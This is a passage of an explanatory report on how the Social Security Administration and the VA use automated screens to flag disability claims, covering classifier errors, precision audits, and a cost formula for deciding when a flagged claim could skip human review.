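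After finding a phrase, the program must also decide whether it describes an ability or a limitation. *Classifying the reported ability in clinical mobility descriptions* (Newman-Griffis, Zirikly and colleagues, 2019) sorted descriptions of activities into "able," "unable," "unclear" and "no information." Its best method had an average F1 score of 77.9% across the four categories, but it missed about one in five of the rare "unable" and "unclear" cases, which are the most important statements in a disability claim file.

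Neither result shows how well a program would do on an ordinary disability file. Physical therapists record movement in detail as part of their job, and all the notes came from a single hospital. Files from many clinics would probably be harder. But both systems are older than today's large language models, which can use the context of a whole document, so current software could score higher.

Kawamoto (2026), a physician and informatics professor at the University of Utah, argued in *Technical Capabilities and Considerations for the Use of AI* at the April workshop that recent models had greatly reduced earlier problems such as hallucination, the invention of facts absent from the source. Kawamoto also presented prototype prediction models built in two days from ten years of patient data, using the transformer, the design behind large language models. AUC measures their performance as the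 chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who didn't. The benchmark figures come from a 2023 study.

| Outcome | Utah prototype | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 85.3% | 79.9% |
| Length of hospital stay | 82.8% | 78.7% |
| Death in the hospital | 96.4% | 94.9% |

The prototypes may have had easier patients or better data than the benchmark, so the differences between the columns prove little. More importantly, a small team can now build a strong predictor from medical records very quickly. A hospital has a definite record of whether a patient died or came back within a month, but no comparable record of whether Carl can stand for two hours or six. The final decision on his claim is an unreliable substitute for one.

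A language model could also summarize the evidence of how well a claimant can function and leave the judgment to the examiner. Kawamoto warned that processing years of notes for SSA claims can be very expensive. His suggested remedies include using smaller models, giving them less data and double-checking less of the output. Each of these could reduce accuracy, since the one useful remark about Carl's feet may be in a note that a cheaper system skips. He also expected the next generation of AI servers to cut the cost by up to a factor of ten.

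Another approach is to ask the claimant directly. The NIH collaboration produced the Work Disability Functional Assessment Battery, a questionnaire about physical and mental functioning. Its answers can't establish an impairment, but once objective findings establish one, SSA considers all relevant evidence. A questionnaire would therefore be most useful in cases like Carl's, where tests confirm the worn discs and nerve damage and the dispute is over how much they limit him.

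Children's claims need another kind of evidence. A child can qualify for SSI without matching a listing if the impairment causes "marked" limits in two of six areas of functioning, or an "extreme" limit in one. The areas include learning, completing tasks and getting along with others, and SSA compares the child with children of the same age who have no impairments. Much of the best evidence is likely to come from schools, so a classifier that reads only medical records would miss it, however accurate it is.

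### How reading goes wrong

Some errors come from taking a phrase out of context. The phrases below are invented, but doctors write similar ones every day.

| Phrase in the record | Careless reading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of metastasis" | The cancer has spread | The doctor found no spread |
| "Father had ALS" | The claimant has ALS | A relative had it |
| "Rule out lupus" | The claimant has lupus | The doctor suspects it and wants tests |
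| "Walks independently with cane" | The claimant walks normally | The claimant needs a cane |
| "Gait not tested today" | The claimant can't walk | Nobody checked |

The first three mistakes make a claim look stronger than it is, so they tend to cause mistaken flags. The fourth makes a claim look weaker and is harder to notice, because unflagged claims get no special attention. A builder can test for these errors by changing a single word. If adding "no" before "evidence of metastasis" barely changes the score, the program is matching words without using their context.

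Copied text is harder to detect because each sentence may be clear. Electronic records make it easy for a doctor to start a new note from the previous one. Suppose Carl's doctor wrote "gait normal" in 2023 and carried the phrase into eleven later notes, while his feet gradually went numb. A foot specialist who examined him in 2025 recorded no feeling below the ankles. A program that counts mentions would find twelve normal results and one abnormal one, although only two examinations took place. Copying can also overstate a disability. If a doctor keeps copying "unable to bear weight" after a broken leg has healed, a three-month problem could appear to meet the twelve-month requirement.

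SSA's image-recognition software identifies duplicate documents, but a new note that repeats an old sentence isn't a duplicate document. A better test for repeated text is to find identical sentences with different dates, keep only the first of each, and score the claim again. A large change means the score depended on repetition. The program shouldn't discard every repeated sentence, though, because some doctors examine the patient again and find the same thing.

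When a record contains diagnoses but little information about function, the classifier may treat the diagnosis as a measure of severity. Carl and the 35-year-old bookkeeper both have worn discs and diabetes with nerve damage. If their notes list the conditions and prescriptions but not how long they can stand, the classifier can separate them only by age, schooling and past work, which can't show whether one is more limited than the other. This problem shows up as nearly identical scores for people with the same diagnoses, even when careful examinations find very different limits.

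A related error can occur when a claimant rarely sees a doctor. The file has few abnormal findings, and a program can score the lack of evidence as good health. To check for this, a builder can take well-documented claims that experts consider allowable, remove half of the records and score them again. The claimants are as disabled as before, so a steep drop in score means it depends heavily on the amount of paperwork. The program would be safer if it reported "not enough evidence" separately from a low score. The DDS could then request more records or pay for an examination.

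Mental impairments combine several of these difficulties. Blood tests and scans seldom measure their severity, and a person's ability to work can change from week to week. Suppose a man with bipolar disorder has lost five jobs in three years. In most of his notes, clinicians describe him as "stable" and "cooperative," because he keeps his appointments only when he is well. And "stable" may mean only that his condition hasn't changed since the last visit. A program that averages the notes would rate him as doing fairly well.

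*Information Extraction Framework for Disability Determination Using a Mental Functioning Use-Case* (Zirikly and colleagues, 2022) describes what a program would need to extract for SSA in cases like this: when the problem occurred, how long it lasted, how severe it was, the circumstances, and who reported it. For the man with five lost jobs, a timeline of missed appointments, hospital stays and dismissals would be far more informative than the average of his notes. If the score varied widely depending on which visits the program included, that would suggest the program wasn't capturing that history.

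AI is also changing the records themselves. Liu reported that about two-thirds of hospitals using software from Epic, a major supplier of electronic records, have AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the note. Kaiser had used them in more than 20 million visits. A scribe might help Carl by keeping a passing remark about his feet that a busy doctor would have left out, or hurt him by dropping it as small talk. SSA asked the National Academies workshop to consider what AI might leave out of records and how the agency could recognize records that AI had created or altered.

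Even accurate AI-drafted notes could skew the scores of a classifier trained on older notes. If AI scribes write longer and more complete notes, claimants whose doctors use scribes may get higher scores without being more disabled. Language models can also produce different outputs from the same file, and suppliers update them often. Liu said that Kaiser's clinicians still review every draft, and he suggested labeling AI-assisted notes, with more detail about the tool and the human edits where the risk is higher. SSA could then use the labels to check whether similar claimants get different scores depending on whether AI helped draft their notes.

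## Measuring whether the flagged claims are the right ones

A classifier can look accurate on the claims it was trained on and do much worse on new ones. To measure a screen's precision, an agency needs claims that were not used to train the classifier and a trustworthy judgment of whether each flagged claim deserved an allowance. SSA has published detailed figures on how many claims QDD flags and how quickly they are processed, but very little on how many of the flags are right.

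### Testing on later claims

Before training starts, the builders should set aside the most recent claims for testing. They might train the classifier on claims filed through 2023, for example, and test it on claims filed in 2024. Splitting all the claims at random would make the results too flattering, though it would be simpler, because the test claims would come from the same years as the training claims, with the same application forms, drug names and DDS habits. In use, the screen always scores claims from a later period. Some people apply more than once, so the builders should also drop from the test anyone whose earlier claim was in the training data.

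Each test claim should contain only the information SSA had when the screen would have run. If the builders use Ruth's file as it stood when her case closed, it may include a staff note marking her illness as terminal, or the examiner's explanation of the decision. The classifier would then be predicting an outcome that is already in the file. The threshold also has to stay fixed during the test. If the builders try twenty thresholds on the test claims and report the best result, that result will partly reflect chance.

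### Checking the scores near the threshold

A good average can hide weak flags. Suppose the scores are meant to be probabilities, the agency flags every claim that scores 95% or higher, and the test gives these invented results:

| Score | Flagged claims | Allowable | Share allowable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or higher | 500 | 495 | 99% |
| 97% to 99% | 300 | 288 | 96% |
| 95% to 97% | 200 | 170 | 85% |
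| All flagged claims | 1,000 | 953 | 95% |

Overall precision is 95%, but the lowest score band holds a fifth of the flagged claims and 30 of the 47 mistakes. Based on their scores, about 96% of the claims in that band should be allowable, but only 85% are. The agency could raise the threshold to 97%, or use a separate batch of claims to correct the scores so that they match the observed rates.

QDD's scores can't be read as the probability that a claim will be allowed. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Selection Process for Quick Disability Determinations* (2012) reports that the cases flagged in September 2011 had scores from 0.6025 to 0.9999. A score of 0.6025 need not mean a 60% chance of allowance, because the score, at least in the version that Abt studied, also reflects expected processing time. SSA could still publish the share of allowable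 claims in each band of scores, which would show how often the lowest-scoring flagged claims are allowable. The inspector general's evaluation examined how thresholds differed between states but did not audit the model, so it doesn't provide these figures.

### Why agreement with examiners is not enough

The simplest test counts a flag as correct whenever the DDS allowed the claim. That is probably good enough for claims like Ruth's. It fails for Paul, whose doctor overstated his limits. If the screen flags his claim and the examiner allows it, the test counts the flag as correct even though both were wrong.

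Denials can also be misleading. An older audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General included claimants aged 50 or older with back disorders, a group much like Carl. The DDSs denied 257,574 of them. Just over half appealed, and judges allowed 80% of those appeals, or 110,311 claims. At least 43% of the people the DDSs denied won later, although some had become sicker or older by then. A screen that had flagged their claims would have scored badly when tested against the first decisions.

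Once a screen is running, the examiner's decision is no longer independent of the flag. In the SSA research note *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, Koudou and Dely (2022) explain that the DDS assigns a flagged case within one working day to an adjudicator with training and experience in priority cases. The adjudicator knows the software rated the claim as strong and may give the claimant the benefit of the doubt. The allowance rate would then partly measure the influence of the flag. An agency can avoid this by first running the screen in silent mode, as Kaiser did with its hospital alerts, so that examiners decide claims without knowing which ones the screen would have flagged.

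In a more demanding test, new reviewers decide a random sample of flagged claims without seeing the score, the flag or the first decision. The agency should mix in some unflagged claims, or the reviewers will realize that nearly every file was flagged as a likely allowance. Two reviewers decide each claim separately, and a third settles any disagreement. They must be able to request missing records and must judge the claimant's condition as of the original decision date. Otherwise, claims from people who became disabled after that date could be counted as correctly flagged.

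Expert reviewers make mistakes too, so the agency should publish how often the first two reviewers disagreed. If they disagreed on 10% of the flagged claims, a reported precision of 99% is hard to trust.

The sample also has to be random. SSA's routine quality reviews can't replace it, because they partly target the decisions most likely to be wrong.

### How many claims to audit

Suppose the reviewers check 300 randomly chosen flagged claims and find no mistakes. The screen may still make some. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 correct claims in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance is 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or just under 1%. If the error rate were any higher, the sample would have contained at least one mistake more than 95% of the time. The agency can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no more than about 1%. The "rule of three" approximates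 this limit by dividing 3 by the number of claims audited.

At QDD's fiscal 2020 volume, a 1% error rate would mean about 1,480 mistaken flags a year. The table gives the highest error rate that remains plausible, at the same level of confidence, for different audits:

| Claims audited | No mistakes found | One mistake | Three mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
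| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

These limits apply to the flagged claims as a whole. If only 30 of the 300 scored just above the threshold and the audit found no errors in those 30, the error rate among similar claims could still be as high as 9.5%. The agency can audit extra claims near the threshold and give each one less weight in the overall figure.

For 300 clean audits to rule out error rates above about 1%, the reviewers must also catch every mistake. If they catch only half, the audits rule out only error rates above about 2%.

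### QDD's volume, speed and severity

Koudou and Dely's figures for fiscal 2020 show how differently SSA handles the two groups. (A case combines all the applications that one person has filed.)

| Fiscal 2020 | Flagged by QDD | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 148,102 | 1,952,096 |
| Share of all cases | 7.1% | 92.9% |
| Median days to a decision | 13 | 100 |
| Average days to a decision | 27 | 113 |
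| Decided within 10 days | 45.5% | 1.2% |

The Quick Disability Determination (QDD) model flagged 11.6% of children's cases and 6.3% of adults'. Average processing times for flagged cases were about double the median because some cases moved slowly, and roughly a quarter took at least 31 days.

Some of the difference in speed comes from selection, since QDD is designed to flag claims whose evidence is easy to get. The pilot in New England offers a fairer comparison. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Quick Disability Determinations* (2007) looked at allowed claims with the ten diagnoses most common among QDD allowances, such as lung cancer and extreme prematurity. Among these claims, flagged ones took 13 days on average and unflagged ones took 50. Some of that gap may still come from differences in how quickly the records arrived.

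A fast decision doesn't always bring fast payment, because SSDI has a waiting period of five full months from the start of the disability. In *National Rollout of Quick Disability Determinations* (2009), the SSA Office of the Inspector General examined a sample of claims flagged in 2008. The sample included 283 people who were allowed SSDI alone. When the DDS allowed their claims, 123 were still in the waiting period, and another 40 died before payments could start. The inspector general had already recommended that QDD concentrate on people who could receive money right away, but SSA declined, citing cost and policy reasons.

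Death records are the strongest evidence that QDD finds very sick people, because a death, unlike an allowance, doesn't depend on an examiner's opinion. Koudou and Dely followed people who applied in fiscal 2015 and eventually received an allowance. Among adults, 32.1% of those with flagged cases died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of the others. Within four years, more than half of the flagged group had died, compared with 11.9% of the rest.

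These death rates don't measure precision because they leave out everyone whose claim SSA denied. If examiners had denied a third of the flagged adults, the death rate among those they allowed could still have been 32.1%. Death is also a poor measure of disability for many claimants. Only 3.4% of the allowed children with flagged cases died within a year, and a child with Down syndrome can qualify for SSI without being close to death.

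### How often examiners allow flagged claims

The inspector general's audit of the pilot, which ran from August through October 2006, found that the DDSs allowed 634 of 667 flagged claims, or 95%. A second audit found that they allowed 537 of 575, or 93%, in a national sample from March through September 2008. Examiners allowed 38.3% of all initial claims in fiscal 2024, according to *FY2024 Allowance Rates* (2024) from NOSSCR, an association of claimants' representatives, so QDD was clearly flagging far stronger claims than random selection would have.

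The 2006 figure covers every claim flagged in the pilot's first three months. The 2008 figure comes from a sample drawn from 40,432 flagged claims, and the auditors didn't explain how they chose it. If they chose it at random, the rate for all 40,432 was probably between 91% and 95%.

The reasons for the 38 unsuccessful claims in 2008 show what an application form can't tell the model:

| Reason | Claims |
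|---|---|
| Could do their past work | 8 |
| Impairment not expected to last 12 months | 8 |
| Could do other work | 7 |
| Impairment not severe | 6 |
| Child's impairment did not meet the standard | 3 |
| Failed a nonmedical requirement | 3 |
| Insufficient evidence | 2 |
| Disability would end if alcohol abuse stopped | 1 |

Someone who writes "breast cancer" on the form may respond well to treatment and return to work within the year. The auditors concluded that SSA had flagged these claims appropriately, given what the claimants had written. Better software might therefore not raise the allowance rate much if it used the same forms, but using medical records could.

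A correctly flagged claim can still be unsuccessful. Of the 33 unsuccessful claims in the pilot, five belonged to people who died during the SSDI waiting period before their claims were decided, and one had gone back to a field office for more nonmedical work. Leaving out those six raises the pilot's success rate from 95% to 96%. Both audits relied on the DDSs' own decisions, so some of the other denials and some of the allowances may have been wrong.

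The 93% figure is also old. SSA was flagging 2.9% of initial claims in the summer of 2008 and 7.1% by fiscal 2020. If it still allowed 93% of the original 2.9% but only 80% of the additional claims, the overall allowance rate would have fallen to 85%. SSA revised the model in 2011 to find more strong candidates, and a better model could have prevented that drop. Koudou and Dely write that SSA raised its targets without sacrificing accuracy, but they give no allowance rate.

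SSA's more recent publications don't show whether QDD flags the right claims. Its *Fast Track Process Public Use Files* run through fiscal 2024 but give only the number and share of cases, not their outcomes. They also combine QDD with Compassionate Allowances, a separate program that identifies claims from a list of conditions that almost always qualify. SSA's web page *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)* says the two programs speed up decisions "while maintaining accuracy" but gives no accuracy figure.

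If the 2008 results still held, examiners would have rejected about 9,000 of fiscal 2020's flagged cases on medical grounds. Those people get an early denial under a screen that only sets priority, but automatic allowance would have given them all benefits.

### What SSA's quality reviews count as accurate

By law, SSA must review at least half of the allowances made by state agencies. The Federal Register (2010) confirms that this includes QDD cases and says that the agencies allow "the great majority" of flagged claims. With that many reviews, SSA should have enough data to estimate the error rate among QDD allowances quite precisely, provided it adjusts for how it chose the cases to review.

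SSA's published findings are vaguer. Since November 2010, SSA had let examiners allow some QDD and Compassionate Allowance claims without a medical consultant's approval. SSA's *Extension of the Expiration Date for State Disability Examiner Authority* (2013) reports that these decisions were about as accurate as those involving a consultant, or possibly more so, and that when reviewers found an error, it was less likely to have changed the outcome. The notice gives no numbers for either finding.

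*The Single Decision Maker Pilot* (Social Security Advisory Board, 2015) is more cautious. The board, an independent federal body, reports that SSA's analysts had too few of these cases for a full statistical analysis. A simple comparison found no significant difference in accuracy, but small samples often miss real differences. With 300 claims in each group, a standard test would usually fail to detect a difference between error rates of 4% and 2%.

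According to the board, SSA defines accuracy as compliance with its disability policy. A decision counts as inaccurate only if the reviewer disagrees with the examiner's reasoning or basis and the problem changed the outcome. By that standard, the DDSs' accuracy ranged from 93.7% to 99.6% between 2007 and 2014.

Another example in the board's report shows how much accuracy findings depend on the method of review. SSA's quality office found similarly high accuracy among judges' decisions, while over the same period a quality division at the Appeals Council was sending back or correcting roughly 20% to 25% of the favorable decisions it examined. The two offices may have looked at different cases and applied different standards. Anyone publishing a precision figure for QDD would need to state who reviewed the claims, what the reviewers were allowed to see and what counted as an error.

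Government Executive's *Lack of timeframes and follow-ups led Social Security to delay some priority* (2024) describes a more recent audit of whether SSA handles priority claims properly once it has them. An inspector general reviewed 180 applications that met the criteria for QDD or another priority program and found that SSA had identified and processed 96% of them as priority cases. That is a good result for case handling, but an application can be handled correctly as a priority case and still be correctly denied.

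### Predicting allowances at the hearing level

PATH, SSA's model for finding likely allowances among hearing cases, has a harder outcome to predict than QDD and must be right more often to improve on random selection. According to NOSSCR's *Daily Dose of Data from SSA* (2025), judges allowed 51% of cases in 2024, up from 45% in 2023. Cases picked at random would therefore be allowed about half the time, compared with 38% of the time for initial claims. The rise also affects calibration. A model that correctly predicted an average allowance rate of 45% in 2023 would have been six points too low a year later, even if it still ranked the cases well.

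The Social Security Administration's inventory of AI uses describes PATH's purpose in one sentence and gives no accuracy figure. Even a high allowance rate among the referred cases would be hard to interpret if the adjudicators knew the model had picked those cases. Ray and Sklar's earlier model was easier to evaluate in this respect, because adjudicators never saw its probabilities.

SSA generally assigns hearing cases to judges at random, so it could score every case without showing anyone the results, wait for the decisions, and compare how often strict and generous judges allowed the highest-scoring claims. If generous judges allowed 95% of them and strict judges allowed 90%, the model would be finding claims that almost any judge would allow. If strict judges allowed only 60%, the outcome of many "likely allowances" would depend on who heard the case.

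### Automated evidence gathering for veterans

The way the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses automation calls for a different test. VA compensates veterans for conditions linked to their military service and rates severity from 0% to 100%, so a claim can succeed in part. In late 2021, it began using software on some claims involving high blood pressure to gather blood-pressure readings and prescriptions from VA's medical records into a summary. A VA employee decides the claim.

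An allowance rate would be a poor measure of this tool, because a veteran can win the claim and still get the wrong rating. VA generally assigns 10% when the lower blood-pressure number is mostly 100 or more, and 20% when it is mostly 110 or more. Suppose VA's records contain six readings, all above 100 but only two at 110 or higher, and a private clinic has faxed in eight more, seven of them at 110 or higher. A summary of VA's records alone supports a 10% rating, but the full set supports 20%, because nine of the fourteen readings are at 110 or higher.

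To test the tool, reviewers who haven't seen the summary would search the whole file for readings and assign their own rating. Comparing their list with the tool's would show how many readings it missed or copied incorrectly, and comparing the ratings would show how often those errors changed what the veteran was paid.

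## Setting the score at which a claim can skip review

A mistaken flag costs an agency little if flags only change the order in which claims are reviewed, but if flagged claims skip review, the agency can end up paying years of benefits to someone who doesn't qualify. The agency can work out how sure it needs to be before a claim skips review by comparing the cost of reviewing the claim with the cost of the wrong allowances that review would prevent.

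### When a flag only changes the queue

If SSA decides Ruth's claim 150 days early, the people she passes wait about 150 days longer in total, assuming her claim takes an average amount of work. Priority therefore makes sense when a day of waiting hurts the flagged claimant more than it hurts the people she passes, and it hurts Ruth much more.

Even a rough model can be useful for ordering a queue. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) covers the hearing-queue model that Ray and Sklar described. SSA officials reported that it identified 10% of cases as likely allowances, when the average rate of fully favorable decisions was only 2.5% to 3%. If both figures describe the same cases, at most three in ten of those identified could have been correct. The officials still found the model useful for moving likely allowances forward, but it would have been far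 too inaccurate for issuing awards.

### The rule for skipping review

Suppose a claim has a known chance of being allowable, and the agency must choose between allowing it immediately and sending it for ordinary review. The choice depends on six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | First example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the claim is allowable | To be found |
| *c* | Cost of the review, including the claimant's wait | $1,500 |
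| *r* | Share of wrong allowances that review catches | 0.5 |
| *L* | Cost of one wrong allowance | $270,000 |
| *w* | Share of deserving claims that review wrongly denies | 0 |
| *H* | Harm of one wrong denial | Not needed when *w* is 0 |

If the agency skips the review, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)·*L*, the chance of a wrong allowance times its cost. If it reviews the claim, it pays *c* for certain. It also risks denying a deserving claimant, which adds *p*·*w*·*H*, and it still misses some wrong allowances, which adds (1 − *p*)·(1 − *r*)·*L*. Skipping is cheaper when

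*c* + *p*·*w*·*H* > (1 − *p*)·*r*·*L*

The left side is what the review costs, and the right side is what it saves. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*r*·*L* − *c*) / (*r*·*L* + *w*·*H*)

Glaze and colleagues take the $270,000, an estimate of a successful claimant's lifetime benefits, from a 2016 study. The other numbers in the table are assumptions. Together, the estimate and the assumptions give a threshold of 133,500 / 135,000, or 98.9%. A claim at that threshold has a 1.1% chance of being a wrong allowance, and a review that catches half of such errors saves an expected $1,500, the same as it costs.

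Allowing for reviewers' mistakes lowers the threshold. If they wrongly deny 2% of deserving claims and each wrong denial does $50,000 of harm, the threshold falls to 98.2%.

Overestimating *p* can cost much more than underestimating it. Under the first set of numbers, reviewing a claim that was certain to succeed wastes $1,500. Skipping review on a claim with a 95% chance saves the same $1,500 but adds an expected $6,750 in wrong payments. An agency that is unsure about a claim should therefore leave it unflagged, so that the claim gets the review it would have had without the screen. The rule also works only if *p* is a real probability, and QDD's combined score is not one.

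The same formula works for a screen that removes only part of the review, with *c* and *r* covering only that part. Suppose a medical consultant's time costs $150 per claim and the consultant catches one in ten of all wrong allowances, in addition to those the examiner catches. With *L* at $270,000 and no wrong denials, the threshold for skipping the consultant is 99.4%. If the consultant catches only one in fifty, the threshold drops to 97.2%.

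### What a wrong allowance costs

The $270,000 excludes Medicare, the federal health insurance that SSDI recipients eventually receive. A better figure comes from the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, which covers allowances that SSA rechecked in fiscal 2024 before paying them. SSA expects 2,477 of the SSDI allowances it reversed to stay denied after all appeals, saving $881 million over the claimants' lifetimes, or about $355,000 each. Roughly a third of that is Medicare.

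For adults who applied only for SSI, the same calculation gives about $51,000. SSI pays less per month and doesn't come with Medicare. The reviews don't cover children, so the report gives no comparable figure for the group that QDD flags most often.

These averages probably fit claimants flagged by mistake better than an average over all flagged claimants would. More than half of the adults allowed benefits through QDD die within four years, so their lifetime benefits are often small. Claimants flagged by mistake are usually healthier, such as cancer patients who respond well to treatment, and could draw benefits for decades unless SSA rechecks their cases.

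Age makes a large difference too. An SSDI award that starts at age 60 can last about seven years before retirement benefits replace it, while one that starts at 35 can last 32 years. At the average payment of $1,634 a month, the totals are about $137,000 and $627,000, excluding Medicare and without discounting later payments. The formula would therefore require more certainty for the younger claimant. SSA might reasonably refuse to set thresholds by age, but a single threshold based on an average *L* will be too strict for some claimants and too lax for others.

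All these figures include the full payment as a loss, though the money still helps whoever receives it. Equitable Growth's *U.S. disability programs provide valuable benefits to low-income recipients* summarizes research by Lee Lockwood and a coauthor, who estimate that SSDI and SSI are worth 64% more than tax cuts of the same cost. They find that payments to people with less severe health conditions contribute to that value, partly because the programs also protect against other misfortunes.

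A "less severe" case can still be eligible, however, as Carl's shows. The research gives good reason to think that the loss to society from a wrong allowance is smaller than $355,000, but it doesn't show how much smaller. SSA also can't pay people who fail the legal test just because the money would help them.

### What a review costs

The Social Security Administration's *Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, part of its fiscal 2027 budget request, puts funding for the DDSs at $2.56 billion in fiscal 2026. Dividing that by the 2.3 million claims that the Washington Examiner reported for fiscal 2025 gives about $1,100 per claim, which overstates the cost because the same budget pays for reconsiderations and for medical reviews of people already on benefits. Counting those decisions too brings the average to about $760 per decision.

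Skipping review would save less than $760 on many flagged claims. The budget covers the cost of obtaining medical records, which an automatic allowance would still need because the words on an application can't establish an impairment. Claims like Ruth's also take less work than average. For comparison, SSA's checks of finished allowances cost about $168 each, because the file is already complete.

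The value of 0.5 for *r*, the share of wrong allowances that review catches, is a guess, because no good estimate has been published. SSA could measure *r* by having an expert panel identify flagged claims that are not allowable, then sending those claims, unmarked, to ordinary examiners.

The pre-payment checks give a rough estimate of *w*. SSA's reviewers reversed 1.6% of the allowances they examined, and the agency expects about 45% of those claimants to win on appeal. If the reviewers were wrong in every case won on appeal, they wrongly denied about 7 in every 1,000 claimants whose allowances they examined. The true rate could be lower, because some claimants may have become sicker between the review and the appeal.

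But the DDSs may make more mistakes on a first decision. In the inspector general's 2008 sample, examiners denied 38 of 575 flagged claims. If 45% of those denials were also wrong, *w* would be about 3%.

The harm of a wrong denial, *H*, depends on whether the claimant appeals. Someone who appeals and wins mostly loses time, but someone who gives up can lose all the benefits. In Meseguer's data, 37% of the workers denied at the first decision never appealed. If the same share of wrongly denied claimants gave up benefits worth $355,000 each, the average harm would be about $131,000, not counting the harm to the others while they waited. The $50,000 in the example may be too low, although people with very strong claims may be more likely to appeal, which would lower the average.

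### What waiting does to claimants

The claimant's wait is another drawback of review. Social Security OIG's *Disability Determination Service's 21 Percent Productivity Decrease* (2025) reports that average processing time rose from 121 days in fiscal 2019 to 219 in fiscal 2023. It reached 240 days in January 2025, according to the Social Security Administration, before falling to about 190 in 2026.

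About 30,000 people died in fiscal 2023 while waiting for an initial decision, a reconsideration or a hearing, according to Nextgov's *30,000 died in fiscal 2023 waiting for disability decisions from Social Security* (2024). On average, more than 1.6 million people were waiting at any time that year, so there were roughly 19 deaths per 1,000 person-years of waiting. Glaze and colleagues cite a GAO count of nearly 110,000 deaths among people appealing a denial from 2008 through 2019.

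These numbers show how sick the claimants are, but not how many would have lived if SSA had decided sooner. Research on what happens after an award has the same limitation. Most SSDI recipients must wait two years for Medicare. Powell, Hartig and Jacobson (2026), in *SSDI Beneficiaries Had Elevated Mortality During The 2-Year Waiting Period For Medicare*, found high death rates during that time. Powell told Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the team wasn't claiming the lack of Medicare was driving the deaths.

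The Accelerated Benefits Demonstration, an experiment that gave new SSDI recipients health coverage without the two-year wait for Medicare, provides better evidence that insurance helps. Prenovitz (2016) reports that this appears to have reduced unmet medical needs and large medical bills, and that more than 20% of people awarded SSDI were uninsured when SSA made its decision. But the wait starts when SSDI entitlement begins, not when SSA decides the claim, so a faster first decision usually doesn't bring Medicare sooner.

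Higher disability payments also reduce mortality, according to *Disability Insurance Income Saves Lives* (Gelber, Moore and Strand, 2018). The economists used records of more than 3.6 million people who joined SSDI from 1997 through 2009. The benefit formula adds 90 cents for each extra dollar of average past monthly earnings up to a certain level, then adds less. They looked for a matching change in death rates at that level, where claimants are otherwise very similar. Their result is about the size of payments over several years, so it doesn't show how much harm comes from receiving the first payment a few months late, especially since awards usually include back pay.

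Waiting can also cost claimants earnings, because someone who takes a job that pays above SSA's limit while the claim is pending can be denied at the first of the five steps. Ruth couldn't work anyway, so she loses no wages by waiting. A claimant who could do some work, or whose claim will eventually be denied, may give up months of wages and find it harder to return to work.

For the sickest claimants, most of the gain from a screen comes from moving them forward in the queue, not from skipping the review. Among adults in allowed QDD cases, 32.1% died within a year of applying. If those deaths were spread evenly over the year, about 17% of the group would die during a 190-day wait, but only about 1% during the 13 days that a flagged case typically took in fiscal 2020. An automatic allowance could save at most those 13 days. When calculating *c*, an agency that already has a priority-only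 screen should therefore put a much smaller value on the wait than an agency with no screen.

### Which numbers matter most

The sourced figures for SSDI are $355,000 for *L*, $760 for *c* and 0.007 for *w*. With the same assumed values of 0.5 for *r* and $50,000 for *H*, the threshold is 99.4%. The table changes one number at a time. The middle column shows how many wrong allowances per 1,000 claims the agency could accept at the threshold.

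| Change | Acceptable wrong allowances per 1,000 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 99.4% |
| *L* = $51,000 (adult applying only for SSI) | 43 | 95.7% |
| *c* = $168 (cost of checking a finished file) | 2.9 | 99.7% |
| *c* = $2,600 (includes delays to other claimants) | 17 | 98.3% |
| *r* = 0.25 | 12 | 98.8% |
| *r* = 0.9 | 3.5 | 99.7% |
| *w* = 0.03 | 13 | 98.7% |
| *H* = $131,000 | 9.4 | 99.1% |

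The benefit program affects the threshold most. A wrong SSDI allowance costs about seven times as much as a wrong SSI allowance, so the acceptable error rate for SSDI is about seven times lower. This supports separate thresholds for the two programs. QDD already has them, although SSA didn't derive them from this rule. The SSI figure is the least complete because it is based on the assumptions that a review costs the same as in SSDI and that a wrong denial does the same harm.

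The cost of review is the next most uncertain input, mainly because nobody knows how to value the delays. The catch rate, *r*, follows, and SSA could measure it. The formula uses only the product of *r* and the benefit cost, *L*, so uncertainty about one matters as much as uncertainty about the other. If reviewers catch a quarter of wrong allowances instead of half, the acceptable error rate doubles.

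Even the lowest SSDI threshold is well above the share of QDD claims allowed in the 2008 sample. If the 38 denials were right, allowing all 575 claims automatically would have cost far more in wrong payments than it saved in reviews. It would also be hard to prove that claims met a 99.4% threshold. Auditors would have to check about 480 claims near the threshold without finding a mistake, by the rule of three.

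### Why the average is the wrong test

The rule applies to each claim separately, so the agency should ask whether the weakest flagged claims meet it. Suppose a screen flags 1,000 claims, and the agency uses the first example's numbers, with a threshold of 98.9%:

| Flagged claims | Chance of being allowable | Net gain per claim from skipping review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 99.8% | $1,230 | $984,000 |
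| 200 | 97.0% | −$2,550 | −$510,000 |
| All 1,000 | 99.2% average | $474 average | $474,000 |

The average claim qualifies to skip review, and skipping review for all 1,000 claims would save $474,000. But reviewing the 200 weaker claims and skipping review only for the other 800 would save $984,000.

The same reasoning applies whenever an agency expands a screen. The decision affects only the added claims, and precision on those claims can be 97% even when overall precision falls only from 99.8% to 99.2%.

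### The same score in two states

SSA's early method gave each DDS its own QDD threshold, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2012). SSA had considered a single national threshold but found that the number of flagged claims would differ greatly from one DDS to another. It decided that the most equitable approach was to give the DDSs roughly equal QDD workloads while still flagging strong claims. SSA didn't set the thresholds by comparing the consequences of different errors.

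Two people with the same score could get different treatment because they lived in different states. In May 2010, 12,638 claims scored within the range of the flagged ones, but SSA flagged only 8,946 of them. The other 3,692 went into the ordinary queue. DDSs decided most of that month's flagged claims within 20 days, but only 4% of the unflagged ones.

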